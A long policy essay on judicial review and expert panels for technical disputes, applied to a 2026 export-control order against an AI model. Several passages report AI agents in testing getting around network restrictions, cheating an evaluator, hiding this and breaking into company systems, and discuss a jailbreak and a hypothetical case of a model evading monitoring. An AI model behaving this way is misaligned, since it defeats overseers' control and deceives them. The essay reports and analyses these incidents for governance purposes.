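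In 1980 the Supreme Court struck down OSHA's new benzene limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (the Benzene case). Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a plurality that before tightening the limit, OSHA had to find that the existing one left workers facing a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, he wrote, is clearly not significant. But a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant if regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2 percent benzene had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal.

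The examples are far apart, and the Court left OSHA to choose a threshold between them. Stevens wrote that the requirement to find a significant risk was not a "mathematical straitjacket". The agency could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and could err on the side of protecting workers too much.

OSHA then estimated that a working lifetime of exposure at 10 parts per million would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, far above Stevens's one in a thousand. It estimated that a limit of 1 part per million would reduce this to 10 deaths per 1,000. In 1987 it adopted that limit, which was the same one the Court had struck down.

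William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that exposure to benzene above 1 part per million during the delay, from 1978 to 1987, would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths from leukaemia. The duty to assess risk was still useful, because OSHA could now say how dangerous the old limit was.

A less famous case is a stronger argument against evidence duties. In 1989 OSHA set limits for 428 substances in a single rule, because setting them one at a time would have taken generations. A federal appeals court struck down the whole rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown that each substance posed a significant risk. Many American workplace limits still date from around 1970.

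The second well-known defeat concerned asbestos. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent ten years preparing a rule under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, and in 1989 it banned most asbestos products in stages. It expected the ban to save 202 lives over 13 years, or 148 if it discounted future benefits, and to cost $450 million to $800 million.

The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991). The court accepted that asbestos kills, but it objected to how the EPA had chosen a ban. The Act required the "least burdensome" measure that gave adequate protection, and the agency had mainly compared a ban with no further regulation. The court held that the EPA should have started with the mildest option and explained why each one was inadequate before moving to a stricter one. It also faulted the agency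 for not properly examining the dangers of substitutes, such as brakes that might work less well.

The judges examined the EPA's figures in detail. The agency's totals put the rule's cost at roughly $2 million to $5 million per life saved. But the court examined products separately and found that the ban on asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. It remarked that swallowing toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

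The EPA did not complete another ban of an existing chemical under that power until 2019. In 2016, Congress amended the law to remove the "least burdensome" test, set deadlines, and require the EPA to decide whether a chemical's risk was unreasonable without considering cost. The agency must still consider costs and alternatives when it chooses a restriction, but only as far as practicable. Congress kept the requirement that judges check for substantial evidence.

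In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban chrysotile, the only kind of asbestos still imported into the United States, and gave some chlorine plants up to 12 years to phase it out. Industry groups challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit. In June 2025 the EPA told the court it would reconsider the ban, but in July it abandoned that plan, which left the rule in force and the challenge pending.

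The Supreme Court was far more lenient in *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that permanently stored nuclear waste would release no radiation into the environment. Nobody could test this assumption because nobody had built a permanent store. The Court upheld the rule without dissent, writing that when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science", a court "must generally be at its most deferential".

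Even so, the Court checked the reasoning. The Commission had admitted the uncertainty, discussed it publicly, and balanced the optimistic assumption about storage with pessimistic ones about other stages of the fuel cycle. The decision made it easier to license nuclear reactors. Judges who defer to regulators on uncertain science will protect permissive decisions as well as cautious ones, so deference may not help people who want stricter AI rules.

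### Which duty blocked the regulation?

These agencies faced three burdens that people often run together: showing a risk, comparing alternatives, and satisfying a demanding court.

| Case | Duty to show a risk | Duty to compare alternatives | Closeness of review | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzene (1980) | Yes | Not the issue | Close | OSHA adopted the same limit in 1987 |
| 428 substances (1992) | Yes, for each substance | Not the issue | Close | Many old limits remain |
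| *Corrosion Proof Fittings* (1991) | Yes | Yes, from the mildest option upwards | Very close | No similar ban until 2019 |
| *Baltimore Gas* (1983) | Duty to consider environmental effects | Not the issue | Light | The rule survived |

Benzene shows that an agency can demonstrate a serious risk when required to, though it may take years. But that requirement can stop regulation when the agency must meet it hundreds of times, as the 1992 case shows.

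For asbestos, the duty to compare every alternative seems to have been the main obstacle, since the EPA lost in court despite overwhelming evidence of danger. The 2016 reform made the risk evaluation more formal and kept the demanding standard of review, but it removed the "least burdensome" test, which had required that comparison. The EPA then began banning chemicals again. If the duty to show evidence of danger had been the only problem, the reform should have made bans harder.

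The comparison is confounded because Congress also set deadlines that forced the agency to act. The strictness of review mattered too, since a more lenient court might have accepted the EPA's general explanation of why milder measures would fail, instead of demanding a calculation for each. The EPA also chose to stop using the power after one defeat, when it could have returned with a better comparison, as OSHA did for benzene. Together, these cases are a good argument against requiring perfect comparisons, but not against requiring a risk assessment.

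An AI agency could run into both problems. Developers release models every few weeks, so an agency that had to prove each risk from scratch would soon face the same burden as OSHA did with its 428 substances. It would do better to establish once that a certain ability is dangerous, and then show only that a particular model has that ability and inadequate safeguards. The possible alternatives to a ban are also practically endless, since engineers can always adjust a filter. A court should ask only whether the agency dealt with the alternatives that the developer or the agency's own advisers proposed.

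How closely a judge reviews the science could depend on the question. If a state forecasts how many criminals would misuse a model next year, the judge should defer almost as much as *Baltimore Gas* calls for, because nobody can know the number in advance. Whether testers reproduced a jailbreak before the state issued the order is a simple question of fact, and the state should get no special deference on it.

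### The June 2026 order in court

None of these standards readily applies to the order against Anthropic. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 lets people ask a federal court to set aside an agency's decision if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from that review and from the usual duty to give public notice and invite comments.

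Courts still hear two kinds of challenge. A company can argue that an order violates the Constitution, for example its guarantees of free speech and due process, or that the agency acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond its powers. The second argument is hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the DC Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend export restrictions on a Chinese shirt maker, holding that a challenger must show a clear violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court repeated an earlier description of such claims as "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a football term for a desperate attempt with little chance of success.

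A judge could ask whether the Commerce Department had any power to treat remote use of a model as an export, but the statute ordinarily prevents the judge from asking whether the department had decent evidence about the jailbreak. Moloney (2025) criticises a related part of the system, the list of foreign parties that need a licence to receive American goods, for its lack of transparency, long delays and limited judicial review. *Out of Control* also complains that export controls have grown from a narrow security tool into broad regulation of commerce without judicial checks. Officials used a power with unusually weak review to make a decision that depended on disputed technical facts.

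On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order anyway and indicated that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). Legion said it had lost the tool at the centre of its development and called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026).

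Legion LegalTech argued in its complaint that the order exceeded the export-control statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Harvard Law Review notes that the company also claimed the models and their answers were informational materials, which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from control. These are mostly legal arguments, and a judge could have ruled on them without deciding how dangerous Fable 5 was.

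No judge decided Legion's challenge to the AI export controls. The government lifted the controls seven days after Legion sued, and the company dropped its case. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). That question is still open, and Lutnick reserved the right to impose the controls again.

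Courts can sometimes decide a dispute that has already ended if it is likely to recur and ends too quickly for a court to rule in time. But a plaintiff has to continue the case, and few customers will pay lawyers to establish a principle once their software works again. A law that relied on ordinary lawsuits would leave many short restrictions unexamined. The law could instead require the government to file its written reasons with a court within days of ordering any restriction, even if nobody sues.

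### Two rulings on the Pentagon's designation

Judges have examined the government's reasons in two cases from Anthropic's other dispute, over the Pentagon's decision to call the company a supply chain risk. Neither case rests on export-control law, and both concern who may sell to the government and its contractors rather than whether the public may use a model.

In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled on orders that told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products permanently and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) opens by calling the record that the government filed to justify these orders "slim". *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*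 (Kelley, 2026) reports that the judge found no meaningful threat to national security and called the supply chain risk designation unlawful retaliation.

The other case went the opposite way. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic asked the DC Circuit to overturn a notice that the Pentagon had issued under a procurement statute. In September a divided panel held that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to keep Claude out of its supply chain (Law360, *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*). Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

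The two courts reviewed different actions under different laws, so their rulings do not strictly contradict each other. Courts also have more reason to defer to a military that declines to buy a product than to a government that bans others from dealing with the seller. Still, the California ruling suggests that a judge who is not an AI expert can recognise a weak justification, even when the government invokes national security.

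### Checking secret evidence

The Commerce Department may have based the June order on classified evidence. A court that ignored such evidence could strike down a necessary restriction, but accepting it without seeing it would mean deferring completely to the department.

The simplest solution is for the judge to read the classified material in private. The procurement statute in the DC Circuit case already lets the government give this material to the court while the company sees only the rest. But a judge reading alone has nobody to point out that a weaker model produces the same result, which was one of Anthropic's arguments against the June order.

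In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the DC Circuit considered a presidential order that forced a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farms near a US Navy site. Congress had barred courts from reviewing the president's decision itself, but the court held that due process entitled the company to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it. An AI developer could make the same argument against an export-control order, though a court would first have to find that the order deprived the developer of property.

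As a further safeguard, British courts can appoint a special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance who sees the secret material and challenges it on the excluded party's behalf. The advocate generally cannot discuss the material with that party after seeing it, which would be a serious handicap in an argument about how a model works. In AI cases, the advocate would need a technical adviser who also has clearance.

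The developer should see much of the evidence about a jailbreak, because secrecy is meant to keep the method from attackers and the developer needs it to repair the model. Intelligence about foreign spies is different, because disclosure could expose a source. An order that rests on both kinds of evidence should keep them separate, so that the developer can answer the technical claim in full even if only a judge and a cleared advocate see the intelligence.

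The government may refuse to show its evidence even to a judge by invoking the state secrets privilege, which sometimes ends a lawsuit. Law360's *Gov't Defeats IP Case By Invoking State Secrets Privilege* describes how the government used the privilege in 2026 to defeat a patent and copyright claim over identification software. An AI law could bar the government from basing a restriction on evidence it withholds from the court. Similarly, judges in American criminal cases can already dismiss charges if prosecutors will not disclose classified information that the defence needs.

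An article in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create a narrow emergency power over AI models. The power would require written determinations, strict time limits, proportionate remedies and judicial review, and the government would bear the burden of proof throughout. The article also proposes a separate body to evaluate models, because without a credible evaluator, officials would impose remedies not based on any tested finding. Such a body would make judicial review much easier, because a judge could compare the order with a technical report written by someone other than the official.

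## Expert panels

Governments can call on several bodies of experts when a technical claim is in dispute. These bodies do four different jobs:

- advising a tribunal in one dispute, as scientists do at the WTO
- summarising the state of knowledge, as the UN's AI panel does
- warning a regulator about a particular model, as the EU's AI panel can
- testing products, as CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) do

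An expert body that does one kind of assessment well may be useless for another. A judge cannot find out from a survey of published research whether a particular jailbreak works. A laboratory may be able to test the jailbreak in two days, but that gives it no special authority on whether people will lose control of AI.

### How WTO panels consult experts

WTO panelists are rarely scientists. Under Article 11.2 of the SPS Agreement, they should seek advice from experts when a dispute involves scientific or technical issues. They can ask an expert review group for a joint advisory opinion, as Sulyok notes, but they have usually questioned scientists individually, which makes it easier to see where the scientists disagree.

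Each panel sets its own procedure, but the usual steps are these:

1. The panel asks both governments whether it needs experts, and in which fields.
2. It asks the relevant international organisations for names, and the governments may suggest others.
3. Candidates send their CVs and disclose any interest that could raise doubts about their impartiality.
4. The governments comment on the candidates and may object, but the panel makes the choice.
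5. The panel drafts written questions and invites the governments to comment on them. Each expert then answers the questions in his or her own field.
6. The governments reply to the answers in writing and question the experts at a meeting with the panel.
7. The panel decides how much weight the answers deserve.

The experts may explain the evidence but may not make the complaining government's case. In *Japan – Agricultural Products II*, the panel drew an alternative to Japan's fumigation tests from its experts' answers. The Appellate Body reversed the finding because the United States had never argued for that alternative. The same limit could work badly for AI, because a small customer such as Legion LegalTech cannot know which filters a developer might have built. A court's experts should be free to tell the judge about an obvious filter.

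The procedure is also slow. The panel in *Continued Suspension*, the second hormones dispute, took three years from its creation to its report.

### The experts in *Continued Suspension*

That panel appointed six experts. Two of them, Jacques Boisseau and Alan Boobis, had taken part in the assessments of the hormones by the joint expert committee of two UN agencies. The EU's own assessment disputed that committee's conclusions, so the panel was asking both men to judge a criticism of assessments they had worked on. The EU objected, but the panel kept them.

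The Appellate Body ruled in 2008 that the appointments were unfair to the EU and had compromised the panel's independence and impartiality. It did not need to find that either man was actually biased. Panels could still ask people from the joint committee to explain the committee's work, but it was unfair to ask them to evaluate the EU's challenge to that work.

The ruling is hard to follow in a small field, because the people who know a hazard best have often already assessed it. This problem is worse for AI than for beef hormones. In June 2026, the people who knew most about Fable 5's safeguards worked for Anthropic, which built them; for Amazon, which broke them and had invested in Anthropic; or for the government and private testers who had attacked them before release. Nearly all of them had money or a reputation at stake in any new assessment.

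The Appellate Body's distinction between explaining and judging offers a partial solution. People from Anthropic and Amazon should explain the jailbreak and answer questions, while people who have not worked on the model decide what the answers imply. The experts' independence also matters less when anyone can repeat the test, and hardly matters if three unconnected laboratories get the same attack code from the same prompts.

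### Two bodies that summarise the research

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the British government's AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, leads the report, and governments nominate its advisory panel. Reviewers of the 2026 edition included staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The report has appeared in two full editions and shorter updates. It draws on published evidence, mentions particular models mainly as examples, and does not recommend policies.

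The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal status. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 from more than 2,600 applicants, according to the UN's *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality. The vote on the appointments was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

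The panel assesses opportunities and risks but does not set rules, and its mandate covers only non-military AI. It could therefore have examined the jailbreak behind the June order, but probably not the claim that Chinese or Russian military intelligence might use the models.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a preliminary report in July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the UN (2026). In September it released a shorter brief on a single incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. The brief draws on disclosures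 by the two companies, an investigation by METR and other research.

The brief shows that the UN panel can examine a named company's conduct within about two months. But the panel has no power to demand evidence, so it depends on what companies disclose and on the access they give to groups such as METR.

### The EU panel and its alerts

The European Commission appointed the scientific panel for the EU's AI Act on 1 June 2026, eleven days before the order against Anthropic (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel has 60 members, the most the rules allow, and most of them work in universities. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs it.

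Unlike the UN panel, the EU panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for advanced models, under *Article 90* of the Act (European Commission, online edition). It must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU or meets the Act's criteria for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the reasons.

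Suspicion is a fairly low threshold for an alert, but the votes are harder to get. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of all members, or 31 of the 60. The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the file. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and, through the Commission, eventually restrict it, but it does not have to do any of this, however strong the alert is.

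The panel may also ask the AI Office to obtain documents from a developer. At least a third of the members, or 20 people, must authorise the request, and the AI Office has another two weeks to assess it. A panel that requested documents and then issued an alert could therefore wait up to four weeks for the AI Office, compared with the eighteen days that the Anthropic order lasted. The developer's reply and the panel's own votes would take additional time.

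The panel is still starting work. On 9 October it held a special meeting about models escaping control. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, dated 25 November, the panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to report every case in which a model had breached containment, say whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed. The Commission's account mentions no qualified alert.

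The investigation into these incidents has also raised doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing (Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)). If it does not, the panel could warn about a model on the market but might have no legal basis for an alert about a more dangerous one in a laboratory.

### The two government testers

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration announced in November 2023, and took its present name in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give it access to major new models before and after release. Its published work includes a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones.

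The British government set up AISI in the same month as its American counterpart and renamed it in February 2025. It is part of the science and technology ministry and, by agreement with developers, also tests models before release. It was among the testers who attacked Fable 5's safeguards, and it ran the exercise in which Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people.

Neither institute licenses models. If one of them finds a serious fault, the developer can release the model anyway unless some other authority intervenes.

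AISI's access also depends on the US government. In July, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, told a minister that the United States had delayed Britain's access to certain advanced models in recent weeks, according to the transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). The June order covered every foreign national, so by its terms Anthropic would have needed a licence before letting British testers examine either model again.

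| Body | Can it see unreleased models? | Does it name individual models? | Must a decision follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | No | As examples, without a verdict | No |
| UN panel | No right of access | It has examined a named company's incident | No |
| EU scientific panel | It can request documents through the AI Office, and the Commission may appoint members to evaluate a model | Yes, in an alert | The AI Office must decide within two weeks, but may decide to do nothing |
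| CAISI | Yes, by agreement | Yes | No |
| AISI | Yes, by agreement | Yes | No |

### Financial ties to developers

The EU's rules bar panel members from any job or contract with an AI provider that could affect their independence during their two-year term. Members must also declare other interests, including relevant interests of close relatives. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* publishes these declarations.

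The rules do not exclude former employees, who may still own shares in the company or have left on bad terms. The public can judge such conflicts only from the declaration. But excluding all former employees would remove some of the few experts who have watched a developer decide whether to release a model. The panel includes Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, and Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests developers' safeguards.

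Members of the UN panel must disclose their interests too, but as of July the UN had not published the declarations. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) made this one of their main complaints in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. The panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They added that this is not evidence of capture. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

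Governments could not agree on detailed principles for the UN's AI panel and adopted a vague founding resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has an assembly of member states that decides its conflict-of-interest rules. Those states also influence the wording of its summary for policymakers, which they approve line by line. The AI panel's findings need no such approval.

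Tucker and colleagues list ways that other scientific bodies handle disclosure of interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its members' declarations in a searchable database, while a committee at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews them in confidence. A public database is better for AI because a developer or critic can spot a conflict of interest that a committee has missed.

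A panel can also admit experts with industry ties but limit their number. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a maximum of three such experts in each of the UN panel's working groups. This seems workable for a group that writes a survey, but a group that decides whether one company's model is dangerous should not include anyone who works for that company or a rival.

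Overlapping roles, like money, can make experts partial. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. All three wanted him for his expertise, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate groups would be. By the logic of *Continued Suspension*, if a government based a restriction on the safety report, Bengio could explain the report to a tribunal, but someone else should judge a challenge to it.

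### Secret evidence

Members of the EU panel sign confidentiality declarations and must follow the EU's rules on classified information. When the AI Office obtains a developer's documents for the panel, only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors (normally two) may see them. An alert needs 31 votes, so normally at least 28 of the members who vote for it will not have read the documents. They can rely on their colleagues' summary but cannot check it against the documents.

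A smaller group would handle secrets better. The panel could let seven members with suitable clearance read everything and vote on the alert. It could then publish the result with as much of the reasoning as possible.

CAISI and AISI are better placed to receive classified evidence because they are part of governments that can clear their staff. Being part of a government also means that outsiders may never learn what they found. Anthropic and an unnamed official gave different accounts of CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards, and a public report from CAISI would have shown which was more accurate. An AI law could require such a body to publish at least its conclusion, its confidence in that conclusion and the kind of test it ran, none of which would help an attacker much.

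### Disagreement about loss of control

Experts disagree most deeply about whether people will lose control of AI systems. The UN panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He argues that all three were present in the Hugging Face incident.

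Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject this reading and argue that the agents did what their developer, OpenAI, had built them to do. In their account, OpenAI gave the agents a fixed goal, blocked the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They argue that calling the incident misalignment shifts the blame from the company to its model, and that existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as evidence of intentions.

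The panel agrees with Tucker and her co-authors that the immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. Tucker and her co-authors' account implies that good engineering and clear liability would prevent most such incidents. The panel is more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, in which case a more capable agent might find a way around even good security.

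Testers could investigate part of this by giving agents legitimate ways to finish their tasks, enforcing the rules, and counting how often the agents still break them. If the agents rarely broke them, that would support Tucker and colleagues' view of current models. No current test can show how agents much more capable than today's would behave. The panel gives no probability of severe loss of control because it thinks no reliable estimate exists.

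The dispute affects what a government should restrict. If careless testing is the cause, the government should require safer test environments and make the company pay for the damage. But changing one company's test environment will not be enough if the cause is how companies train agents.

### Consensus reports and published dissents

The task of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI includes recording disagreement as well as consensus, according to its *Preliminary Report* (2026). Tucker and colleagues complain that the report nevertheless presents a consensus, qualified only by a note that no member endorses every point. They want the panel to set out competing views and the basis for each.

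Suppose a twelve-member panel has to advise whether a model could evade its developer's monitoring. Eight members think this very unlikely because the model makes too many mistakes. The other four have found a specific method that worked in 3 of 20 trials. The panel might agree to report that evasion "cannot be ruled out", but that is true of every model, so it expresses only theoretical uncertainty, which cannot support a restriction. The four dissenters' result is far more useful. If the panel published it as a minority view, a government could act on it and others could examine it.

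Requiring consensus makes panel members answer each other's objections and gives readers one text instead of several. Published dissents make it easier for a government to pick the opinion that suits it. A panel can reduce this problem by requiring dissenters to cite their evidence and say what result would change their minds.

If the European Medicines Agency's scientific committee cannot agree on a new drug, EU law already requires its opinion to state the majority position, the dissenting positions and the reasons for the dissent. An AI panel could do the same for a decision about a particular model. A broad survey of research would probably need only to describe the main positions and where they disagree.

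### The June 2026 dispute before an expert body

CAISI was the existing body best placed to examine the claims behind the order because it already had testers and access to Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic, it had also tested Fable 5's original safeguards. The EU panel would have been too slow. Its alerts can only warn about a model, and it has no procedure for finding that a restriction lacks evidence.

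CAISI could have settled two of the disputed facts in a day by publishing its existing records of whether government testers had reproduced the jailbreak before 12 June and what CAISI had concluded about the original safeguards.

The main technical dispute would have taken longer to settle. CAISI would probably have needed two days to reproduce the jailbreak and five to try the same tasks on other public models. During those five days, a second team could have tried the technique on attacks that weaker models couldn't carry out. With three more days to check and write up the results, CAISI could have reported on 22 June, ten days after the order. This seems realistic, because government testers examined Anthropic's changes to the safeguards within the eighteen days the order lasted.

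The government could have restored Fable 5 eight days sooner if the model had refused the harder requests, while compliance would have given Lutnick the published evidence that his order lacked.

CAISI could not have settled the rest of the dispute. Determining whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos required access logs and intelligence, and testing a model cannot show what the two sides said to each other or why officials acted.

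CAISI also belongs to the department that issued the order and that Lutnick heads, so critics would have had reason to doubt a finding in his favour. The department could have addressed their doubts by licensing AISI to repeat the tests, since the British institute did not report to Lutnick and had already worked on Fable 5's safeguards. But AISI had also assessed those safeguards before release, so at least one reviewer of its results should have come from outside both institutes.

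## Science courts

A science court is a proposed hearing in which advocates argue opposite sides of a technical dispute before scientist judges, who rule on the facts but not on what the government should do. In a science court on the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic and the Commerce Department would have had to defend their technical claims under questioning from each other. Nobody has held a full science court on a major public issue, but a governor once tried to convene one, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once ran something similar.

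### Kantrowitz's proposal

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment" in 1967. *Science Court* (Jurs, 2010) explains that Kantrowitz was concerned about "mixed decisions", which depend partly on unsettled science and partly on moral or political choices. Governments usually took such questions to advisory committees. Kantrowitz objected that committee members often arrived with their minds made up and did not answer to the public.

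Arthur Kantrowitz wanted to separate the scientific questions from the moral and political ones, keep the judges separate from the advocates, and publish the results. In 1975 he added cross-examination and a permanent group of judges. By then scientists were disagreeing in public. Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* that hundreds signed a newspaper advertisement against nuclear power and hundreds of others signed one in favour.

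In 1976 President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force, with Kantrowitz as its chair, to design an experiment. The sociologist Allan Mazur drafted most of its report with him. The procedure had six steps:

1. The organisers choose a pending government decision that depends on a scientific dispute.
2. Interested groups apply to argue each side, and the court picks an advocate for each, much as an agency picks a contractor.
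3. The organisers appoint at least three judges, who are established scientists from neighbouring fields with no connection to the dispute. A referee keeps the hearing fair.
4. Each advocate lists factual claims, and the other side accepts or challenges them. Claims about policy are not allowed.
5. The advocates present evidence on the challenged claims at a public hearing and cross-examine each other.
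6. The judges publish the claims that both sides accept, their findings on the others, and the questions that the evidence cannot settle.

Kantrowitz wanted judges from neighbouring fields because they could follow the evidence without already having an opinion on it. Their report would have no legal force. Mazur had used nuclear power to explain the limits of their role. Judges could say whether a given dose of radiation would cause a certain number of cancers, but not whether that number was acceptable in exchange for electricity.

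About 250 people discussed the plan at a meeting in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976, and by January 1977 the leaders of 28 scientific organisations had endorsed a trial. Jimmy Carter, who replaced Ford as president that month, had supported the general idea, but his White House had other priorities, and the trial never took place.

### The Minnesota power line

Two electricity cooperatives were building a high-voltage line across farmland in western Minnesota, and many farmers objected. In 1977 the state's new governor, Rudy Perpich, suggested a science court. A mediator opened negotiations between the utilities and their opponents, but could not get them to agree on a procedure. In December the protesters were still calling for a science court and a halt to construction in their newsletter, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *Power Line Controversy*, but the proposal had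 failed by the spring of 1978.

The dispute continued without a science court. In January 1978 Perpich made 175 state troopers available to control the protests. The line began commercial operation on 1 August 1979. Vandals shot out at least 9,500 insulators and, over five years, toppled sixteen towers, according to MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020).

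Critics took this as proof that science courts would never work, while supporters said the dispute had gone too far before anyone suggested a court. Banks (1980) concluded in *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* that such a court could help when scientists disagreed about a narrow regulatory question, but not once the controversy had spread to the public. The Minnesota case shows that a voluntary court cannot meet if the parties won't agree to its rules, and that facts about power lines may not satisfy people who object to having one on their land. No hearing took place, so the case doesn't show how well one would have worked.

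Mazur had more success with a smaller experiment on a similar dispute in New York State. He asked Robert Becker and Andrew Marino, two scientists who thought the electromagnetic fields around power lines were hazardous, to list their factual claims. Scientists on the other side called the claims vague and untestable. Becker and Marino revised their list, and their opponents generally found the new version much better. The two sides had testified at the same regulatory hearings but had never discussed their disagreements directly.

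Kantrowitz ran similar exercises at universities on the chemicals that leaked at Love Canal, in New York State, and on missile defence. Mazur noticed that the two sides always disagreed about less than they had thought, and that nobody could settle the remaining disagreements, usually because data were lacking. So he decided that the judges were unnecessary. A referee could help the two sides write down what they agreed and disagreed about, and policymakers could use what they wrote.

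His reasoning is weaker for AI models because testers can often find out within days whether a jailbreak works, whereas nobody could have produced the missing data on power lines during a hearing. Judges who can order tests would have more to do than Mazur's judges would have had.

### The board of inquiry on aspartame

In July 1974 the FDA approved the sweetener aspartame, made by G. D. Searle. John Olney, who studied how certain amino acids affect the brain, and James Turner, a lawyer, objected that it might cause brain damage in children. They gave up their right to a formal legal hearing in exchange for the FDA's first public board of inquiry, a panel of three scientists from outside the agency.

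The board did not meet for more than five years. Investigators questioned the quality of some of Searle's animal studies, so the FDA suspended the approval in December 1975 and had 15 of the studies audited. It decided in 1979 that the data were usable. According to the FDA's *Aspartame; Commissioner's Final Decision* (1981), Olney, Searle and the agency's food bureau nominated candidates, and the acting commissioner chose a brain scientist, a pathologist and a nutritional biochemist. They heard three days of testimony, starting on 30 January 1980.

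On 1 October the board ruled that aspartame would not increase the risk of brain damage. But it found that the rat studies did not rule out brain tumours and even suggested that aspartame might cause them. It withdrew the approval pending more animal tests.

FDA commissioner Arthur Hull Hayes, who was new to the job, made the final decision. He took advice from a team of six, and all three of its statisticians doubted that Searle had proved aspartame safe, according to UPI (1987). In July 1981 Hayes upheld the board on brain damage, overruled it on tumours and approved the sweetener. The law required Searle to establish a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, and Hayes thought the data met that standard. The FDA has since reviewed more than 100 studies and still considers aspartame safe for the general population, apart from people with a rare genetic disorder.

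The later studies support Hayes's decision, but they do not show that the board misread the evidence available in 1980. Part of the trouble was that the FDA had asked the board whether aspartame should be allowed, as well as whether it might cause tumours. If the board had reported only on the rat studies, Hayes could have accepted its findings and explained why they were good enough for approval. They would still have disagreed in part, because Hayes found that aspartame would not cause brain tumours and the board thought it might.

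### Objections to a science court

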